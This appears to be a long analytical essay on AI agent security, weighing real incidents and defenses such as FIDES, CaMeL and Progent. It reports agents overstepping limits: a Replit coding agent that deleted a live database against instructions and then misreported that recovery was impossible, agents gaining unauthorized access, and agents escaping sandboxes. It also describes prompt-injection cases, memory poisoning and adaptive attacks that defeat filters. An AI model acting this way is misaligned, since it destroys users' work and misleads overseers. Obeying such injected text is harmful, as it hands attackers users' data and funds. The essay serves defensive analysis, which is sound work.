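In attacks on real victims, attackers have often used the simpler method of getting their own code installed. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, lists postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email. Its publisher released 15 clean versions and then added code that stole the emails.

An added capability opened this route, because only someone who wanted an agent to send email would install the package. The malicious code ran whenever the agent used the tool as intended, so the thief's chance of success didn't depend on how well the model resisted manipulation. The loss depended on which emails passed through the tool. A company that used it only for routine shipping notices would have lost much less than one that used it for contracts or password resets.

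A 2026 case involving a coding agent had more serious consequences. OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) describes a code change, co-written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, that added a malicious package to an autonomous trading agent. The package gave the attackers access to users' cryptocurrency wallets, and the entry links it to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. The entry's AI-generated summary mentions thefts of crypto assets and sensitive data but gives no amount.

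Claude, the coding assistant, helped bring in the malicious package, and the trading agent's access to wallets made the agent a valuable target for thieves. Claude's ability to add packages was an entry point, but not a new kind, because human programmers also install malicious packages by mistake, and the attackers would have gained the same access if a person had written this change. If the trading agent had been able to suggest trades but not access the wallets, the attackers might still have stolen data, but they could not have taken the money through the agent.

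### The Binance theft

The largest loss in these cases came on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, published by The Record, that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea has rejected the accusation.

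Binance published its first account of the theft on 3 November. The table follows the summary in *Binance* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

| Date | What the attackers did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | Tricked a wallet engineer into downloading a tampered developer tool | Knowledge of who worked on the wallets |
| September | Posed as an employer and gave a second engineer malicious code to download | Control of his computer |
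| 20 October | Used his computer together with an internal AI tool | Control of two wallet developers' computers |
| 29 October | Ran a malicious script from one developer's computer with the other's credentials | About $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency |

AI also played an incidental part at the start of the incident. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, reports that the first engineer was setting up an AI coding tool when he clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Landymore's headline attributes the hack to "vibe coding," or programming by giving instructions to an AI, but an engineer could have downloaded the same file for any other project. Binance also detected that infection and replaced the computer.

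The internal AI tool mattered more. It helped the attackers get from an employee's computer, which they already controlled, to two others. In the permission graph, it was therefore one of the arrows leading toward the wallets, not the entry point to the company. Press accounts of Binance's report say that the attackers used the tool, but not whether they tricked its model or simply gave it instructions from the employee's computer. If they simply gave it instructions, these would have looked like requests from its legitimate user, and resistance to injected text would have made no difference.

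In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the only new element was the victim's use of an AI tool, not the attackers' use of AI. He listed the rest as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and said "none of it required a model." Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial reason to stress fake interviews, but his list agrees with the sequence Binance described.

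How much of the loss can fairly be assigned to the AI tool depends on whether the attackers could have reached the two developers' computers without it. If q is the chance that they would have found another way and still completed the theft, removing the tool would have lowered the expected loss by

(1 − q) × $6.3 billion.

If the tool was the attackers' only way through, it accounts for the full $6.3 billion. If they had a nine-in-ten chance of succeeding without it (q = 0.9), it accounts for $630 million. There are reasons to think q was high. The attackers had already compromised two engineers' computers by conventional means and had spent months on the operation. The FBI also holds TraderTraitor responsible for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. But outsiders cannot calculate q, and even Binance may struggle to, because the attackers destroyed their tools and traces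 as they went, according to its chief executive.

Even if q were zero, it would be unfair to attribute the whole $6.3 billion loss to the AI tool, because the same calculation would attribute all of it to each of the other steps the attackers needed. Dividing the loss equally would make the tool's share depend on how the steps are counted. With Segal's five conventional steps, the tool would account for a sixth of the loss, or $1.05 billion, but if the fake recruiter and the malicious file counted as one step, its share would rise to $1.26 billion.

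The script's access explains the size of the loss. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the script ran against Binance's wallet-signing service, which could authorize transfers from wallets connected to the internet. Within four minutes, the attackers had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. According to Reuters, they were still removing funds nearly four hours after the first theft. If the service had refused to sign more than $100 million in transfers without separate approval, and the attackers had not obtained that approval, the loss would have been about 98 percent smaller.

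The AI tool therefore helped make the theft possible but contributed little to its size, which came mainly from the amount of money in the wallets and the power of the signing service. The final loss should be smaller than $6.3 billion, because Binance said that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

### Accidents without an attacker

An agent can do serious damage even if no attacker can reach it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, even though he had told it not to make changes. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered.

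The harm came from the agent's permission to change the live database. Removing input channels would not have prevented the accident, because nobody had planted an instruction for the agent to find. If the agent had been working on a test copy, the same mistake would have wasted little more than Lemkin's time. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

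*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorized access to external systems. The harm depended on what the agents could reach over a network and how well they could exploit it.

The equation for expected loss from hostile inputs gives zero for all these cases, because there were no hostile inputs. To include accidents, it needs a second part:

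expected loss = (hostile inputs × chance that each succeeds × loss per success) + (tasks × chance of a damaging mistake × loss per mistake).

If an agent meets 50 hostile inputs a year and each has a 0.5 percent chance of hijacking it, its owner should expect one hijacking every four years. If the agent also performs 10,000 tasks a year and makes a damaging mistake in one in 20,000, the owner should expect one such mistake every two years. Closing input channels would reduce only the number of hijackings, while removing dangerous permissions would make both hijackings and mistakes less harmful.

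Accidents, however, may cause much smaller losses on average than attacks, because an attacker looks for the most profitable thing an agent can do. A mistake is also less likely to come with a deliberate attempt to hide it, although Replit's agent did mislead its user about whether he could recover the data.

### Why so few attacks are on record

Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on advice from 23 experts, found that research on attacks against AI systems is extensive but that there are "relatively few documented operational incidents". One reason is that criminals usually prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stealing passwords, as the Binance attackers mostly did. The small number of known hijackings may therefore be due more to attackers' alternatives than to agents' resistance.

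Some attacks are also hard for victims to notice. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company security software might have recorded nothing. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, and a user who saw the result would probably have thought an image had failed to load.

Poisoned memory is especially difficult to trace because the harm may come long after the attack. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognizes a compromise that built up gradually. The Act also doesn't specify that the logs must record tool calls or changes to memory. An investigator might find that an agent made a bad payment but not who planted the note in its memory that caused it.

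People who do notice an attack may have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that an engineer who runs malicious code during a job interview can't report it without admitting that he was looking for another job. Segal says he has no information that this happened at Binance, but any company could face the same problem. Companies may also prefer not to publicize an attack that their customers haven't noticed.

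A theft of $6.3 billion, however, is almost impossible to hide. Suppose that of 10,000 hijackings, 9,990 do little damage and ten are disastrous. If one in 1,000 of the minor cases and nine in ten of the disasters become public, people will hear of about ten minor cases and nine disasters. Nearly half of the known hijackings will be disastrous, although the true share is one in 1,000. Published incidents can therefore show that very large losses are possible, but averaging them will greatly overestimate the loss from a typical hijacking.

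One large case can also dominate a total, as expected if losses are heavy-tailed. Greig cites an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis that suspected North Korean hackers stole more than $13 billion in cryptocurrency from 2021 through 2026. If that total includes the Binance theft, that one incident accounts for nearly half of six years' losses. A study that ended in September 2026 would have produced a very different result.

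### Counts of incidents and attempts

Survey questions are often too broad to make up for missing cases. *aiAuthZ* cites a survey, via the news site Help Net Security, in which 88 percent of organizations reported a "confirmed or suspected AI agent security incident" in the previous year. That figure includes suspicions, and an agent that briefly saw the wrong file could count the same as one that emptied an account. It doesn't show how attackers got in or what they took, so it can't support either claim about added capability.

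Other figures in *aiAuthZ* come from Beam AI, a company that sells AI agents. One is that tampered versions of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, were downloaded about 47,000 times in three hours. Automated systems may download the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims could be far lower than the number of downloads. A single download by a company that keeps valuable passwords on its servers could also do more harm than thousands of others.

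*aiAuthZ* says that a state-sponsored group used "hijacked coding agents" for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. The numbers come from Anthropic, which reported the campaign in November 2025. But according to Anthropic, the spies were themselves using its coding agent, Claude Code, and had persuaded it that they were doing legitimate security testing. They succeeded against only a few of the targets. The case shows how a capable agent can help an attacker, but the spies did not get in through the victims' own agents, so it is not evidence about the risk of giving those agents more inputs or permissions.

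Lists of incidents can also make the record look fuller than it is. *aiAuthZ* includes two software vulnerabilities among its "publicly reported incidents," though a vulnerability may have had no victims. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes the attack landscape through five "incidents and studies." One is a coordinated attack through agent skills, but others are a scan of 42,447 skills and a project in which researchers had a language model write 1,300 malicious tools. All five are relevant to security, but only attacks with victims provide evidence about actual losses.

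Measurements of hostile text come closer to showing how many attacks agents encounter. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for hidden text addressed to AI. It found that projects most often used such text to instruct their own agents. Counting every hidden instruction as an attack would therefore greatly overestimate exposure.

The same study cites research that found hidden injections in about 1 percent of real résumés. A hiring assistant reading 1,000 such résumés would encounter about ten hostile inputs, which is substantial exposure for one ordinary task. If the assistant only ranks candidates for a recruiter to review, each successful injection might lead to little more than a wasted interview. Hostile inputs can be common where losses are small, whereas a single operation in the Binance theft cost billions.

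Even these measurements don't show how often the attacks worked. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, but those were threats to the whole company, so one successful theft out of 58 threats is not the success rate for attacks on its AI tool. To calculate that rate, a company would have to record every hostile input the tool received, including those it did not act on.

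Pustozerova and colleagues note that no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving agents. They propose that reports include the agent's tool use, its level of autonomy, and what it read from and wrote to memory. With those details, an investigator could often work out which channel an attack came through and which permission made it harmful. These reports would still leave out failed attacks, because an attack that an agent ignores doesn't normally count as an incident.

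## What defenses show about cutting inputs and limiting powers

Incidents seldom show how much each effect contributed, because nobody can rerun them with one thing changed. When researchers test defenses, they can change one thing at a time. They can keep hostile text from an agent without changing its powers, or let it read everything but limit what it can do. They can then compare how many attacks still work and how much ordinary work the agent still completes.

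### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three properties in one agent: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending him the data, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison says in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta* that the way to send information out is generally the easiest to remove, and companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by removing it. They can't do this for users who combine tools themselves. A single MCP server for GitHub had all three properties, since it could read public issues, access private code and publish changes.

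The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harms. The rule lets an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

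Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads new mail, searches its user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam email with instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Meta describes three ways to prevent this.

| Change to Email-Bot | What it can still do | What the change reduces |
|---|---|---|
| It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Search the inbox and write to anyone | Hostile inputs |
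| It has no sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment | Read strangers' mail and write to anyone | Loss per success |
| It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Read strangers' mail and search the inbox | Loss per success |

Meta writes that following the rule means the severity of security risks is "deterministically reduced." That fits the versions that take away the bot's private data or restrict its recipients, because spam can still hijack the bot but gains the attacker little. The version that reads only trusted senders works by cutting inputs instead, so the spam never reaches the model. That bot keeps all its powers, and an attacker who takes over a friend's account can steal as much as before.

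The opposite mislabeling also occurs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes hiding tools that a task doesn't need and calls the set of visible tools "an attack-surface control." But hiding a payment tool doesn't reduce the number of ways strangers can reach the model.

### Objections to the Rule of Two

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe." In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive category includes every system that matters to the user's security, not only private ones, so an agent without such access could change things only in a place like a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk."

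This reply works for an agent that pays invoices, because the company's bank account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. But the rule then depends on the developer's judgment of what is sensitive. A developer might consider the company's account on a public forum unimportant, even though a hijacked agent could use it to post links to malware.

Meta acknowledges that an agent without the power to act can still mislead its user, but considers this one of the less serious outcomes of a prompt injection.

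The categories also overlap. An inbox is private, but anyone can write to it, and Willison calls email a "perfect source of untrusted content." An agent with access to an ordinary inbox already has two of the three properties. Meta suggests that a coding agent with access to internal systems could filter its data by author, with people reviewing anything the filter wrongly rejects. This helps only if the software can identify who wrote each piece of text, which can be hard when a trusted colleague forwards a stranger's email.

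Supervision is the weakest exception to Meta's rule, because people approve warnings without reading them. Meta concedes this and adds that approval is poorly suited to agents running in the background. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, recommends requiring approval only for rare and irreversible actions so that people get fewer requests. Meta also says that its rule does not address agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that developers should use it alongside least privilege.

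### Keeping outside text away from the planner

A developer can split an agent so that the part that chooses actions doesn't read hostile text, instead of restricting the whole agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Combined data gets the stricter labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol.

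Suppose a user asks FIDES to check her last three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

1. The planner, which is the model that chooses actions, requests the emails. FIDES stores their text in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. The quarantined model reads them but can answer only yes or no.
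3. The planner reads the answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planner does not open.
4. The planner asks the calendar tool to create an event from that variable. Ordinary software checks the labels against a security policy before the call runs.

A hostile email might cause the quarantined model to report a meeting that doesn't exist. But the planner receives only a yes or no from that model, so an instruction in the email to forward the inbox cannot reach the planner.

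Google DeepMind's CaMeL has a similar structure. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL's planner uses only the user's request to write its plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

FIDES's policies combine two rules. An integrity rule allows an important action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. A confidentiality rule allows data to go only to people entitled to read it. Costa and colleagues note that the confidentiality rule doesn't prevent injection by itself but limits what an injection can achieve. FIDES addresses both attack surface and severity, because its variables keep hostile text from the planner and its policies withdraw powers if the planner reads that text anyway.

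The formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Let g be the effect that a particular series of actions has on stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the data that differ only in their secrets. If ≈ means that an attacker cannot tell two versions apart, then

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

If its labels are correct, FIDES guarantees that an agent's actions never copy a secret to a place where an attacker can see it. The attacker may still learn something from which actions the agent chose. If an agent emails a supplier only when a confidential budget has money left, the email reveals that there is money. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee because it would forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. FIDES also doesn't prevent attacks that merely distort a summary.

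Costa and colleagues tested the parts of this design separately in AgentDojo, so their results allow a direct comparison of cutting inputs and limiting powers. The completion rates below are averages over AgentDojo's four settings, without attacks. The version of FIDES they tested left out the yes-or-no restriction and let the planner open variables when needed.

| Design | What it restricts | Successful injections (GPT-4o) | Tasks completed (GPT-4o) | Tasks completed (o1) |
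|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Nothing | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| All untrusted text hidden | Inputs | 0 | 47% | 18% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | Powers, once it has read untrusted text | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES without policies | Inputs, in part | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES with policies | Both | 0 | 50% | 61% |

Hiding the text and restricting the actions each stopped every attack, so the two defenses did equally well on security. We would expect this if an attack needs both a source and a harmful action.

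The two defenses differ more in how many tasks the agent can still complete. With o1, the stronger reasoning model, the agent completed over twice as many tasks under policies that restricted its powers as it did with all untrusted text hidden. With GPT-4o, it completed slightly more with the text hidden, but some of those successes were guesses, such as picking a highly rated hotel without seeing the ratings. The results also depend on the type of task. GPT-4o completed 73 percent of travel tasks under the policies and 43 percent with the text hidden, because the policies left many travel tools available. For tasks in the messaging service Slack, it completed 20 percent under the policies and 38 percent with the text hidden.

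Some of the lost tasks were ones that FIDES is meant to block. For example, a user who asks an agent to follow the payment instructions in a file is asking it to let outside text control a payment, which is also what an attacker wants.

The zeros need some qualification, because AgentDojo's own checker counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspecting the runs. Their reasons for excluding attacks included that the policy had blocked the action or had deliberately allowed it.

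### Permissions for one task at a time

Least privilege leaves the agent's inputs open and restricts only its actions. Progent (Shi, He et al., 2025) writes a new set of permissions for each task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. A language model uses this request to write a policy that allows the agent only to search for that email. Alice's list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for that. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the policy so that the agent can message only that account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't allow the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

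The injected text might also fool the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore uses a logic solver to check whether

A(new) ⊆ A(old),

where A is the set of tool calls that a policy allows. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. An attacker therefore cannot expand the agent's powers unless someone, or a rule that the user has set, approves the change.

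With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB, with little effect on the agent's usefulness. But these tests assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, so the solver's check gave no protection. The 1.0 percent therefore depends partly on how well the policy-writing model resists injected text. Another test measured the effect of the permissions themselves better, because the model wrote the policy before the agent read anything and never updated it. Attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time in that test, so limits on powers alone stopped about 94 percent of the attacks that had worked without Progent.

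Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs. For example, if a user asks an agent to choose and buy a laptop, a product page can still lead the agent to choose the attacker's laptop.

A low success rate can also hide permissions that no attack happened to use. To find them, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, presented five defenses with thousands of tool calls that AgentDojo's tasks did not require. They weighted each call by its potential harm, from 1 for a needless read to 27 for an irreversible action affecting money or other people, and calculated

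leakage = weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls offered.

In one task, the agent has to raise a rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed this change but would also have let the agent set the rent to zero.

| Defense, with Claude Sonnet 5 making its decisions | Leakage | Benchmark attacks it would allow | Tasks completed without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
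| Permission Assistant (a model judges each call) | 8% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 10% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A (a model writes permissions once per task) | 11% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto Mode | 30% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% → 89.0% |

The leakage figures for the first four defenses are too close to rank, but the loss in usefulness ranges from zero to 35 percentage points. Tighter limits therefore do not necessarily make an agent less useful. Sharma and colleagues also wrote a policy from the benchmark's own solutions, and it leaked only 0.2 percent, so most of the permissions that the defenses left open were unnecessary for the work.

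### Attackers who adapt

Defenses that try to recognize hostile text do badly against attackers who revise their attempts. Willison describes a study by Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues that retested 12 published defenses. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks beat most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, and human contestants beat them all. One filter, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack but only 29 percent of the adaptive ones. The 12 defenses relied on prompts, training, filters or hidden checks, and none completely closed an input channel or limited the agent's permissions.

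The most important difference among these defenses is whether they depend on a model's judgment. Software that discards all mail from unknown senders blocks a stranger's email however it is worded, and clever wording can't give an agent a credential it lacks. A model can also be used to cut inputs, by judging whether an email looks hostile, or to limit powers, by judging whether a tool call looks dangerous, but clever wording might fool it.

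Han (2026) shows in *Weighing the Envelope* that added text can undo a text-based safeguard. Han attached a warning to a malicious tool, telling agents to inspect its code before using it and not to use it if they couldn't inspect it. With the warning, agents failed to refuse in 9.4 percent of runs, down from 90.6 percent. When the agent's memory also contained a false record that the user had approved the tool, the share rose to 61.7 percent. Han notes that permission limits fail only if the attacker persuades the model and the permissions also allow the harmful action.

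The case that permissions work against adaptive attackers still rests more on this reasoning than on tests. Costa and colleagues used one fixed attack, and Progent's main results come from the benchmarks' own attacks. An adaptive attacker would look for mislabeled data, a harmful action that the policy permits, or a person who approves everything. Such openings exist, since CaMeL and Progent would have allowed some of the attacks in Sharma and colleagues' tests.

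### How much work the agent can still do

Owners may reject a defense that makes an agent much less useful. McKerchar says that companies have seen trial projects fail because they restricted agents too heavily, and that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL when he wrote.

Cutting an agent's inputs prevents it from doing any job that depends on them. An assistant that ignores email from strangers can't answer a new customer. If it can instead read the customer's email and draft a reply but not send it, the owner loses some convenience but keeps most of the benefit. Limiting powers removes more of the benefit when the agent's job is to act on what outsiders write, such as processing refund requests.

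The way a developer limits an agent's powers also affects how many tasks it can complete. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that SEAGENT, which enforces fixed rules on tool use, completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's applications apart, lost up to 34 percent. A defense can also lose tasks by failing to predict which tools they will need. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a plan made from the user's request alone cut the attack success rate by about 93 percent, but at least 15 percent of harmless tasks needed a tool the plan left out.

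### Whether the protection lasts as models improve

If models become better at ignoring injected text, both kinds of defense will prevent fewer attacks. The auditing study measured its 93 percent reduction on recorded runs of an older agent, which had obeyed 45.7 percent of attacks. A newer agent with no defense obeyed none in 20 runs, although it read the injected text every time. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a true rate above 10 percent, and the attacks were not tailored to the newer agent. By contrast, *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models and found that the more capable ones tended to be easier to trick into misusing their privileges.

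Better models might lose less performance to defenses because they are more skilled at completing tasks despite the restrictions. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of policies with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. But in Sharma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 points with Sonnet 5 and only 4.1 with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Haiku also completed more tasks under CaMeL than Sonnet did.

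Limits on an agent's powers work only if the agent can't find a way around them, and a more capable agent may find one. McKerchar reports several cases of agents escaping from sandboxes, sometimes because they could not finish a task inside. Closing an input channel keeps outside attackers from using it as long as the agent can't reopen it, but it doesn't restrain an agent that causes damage while pursuing its own user's task.
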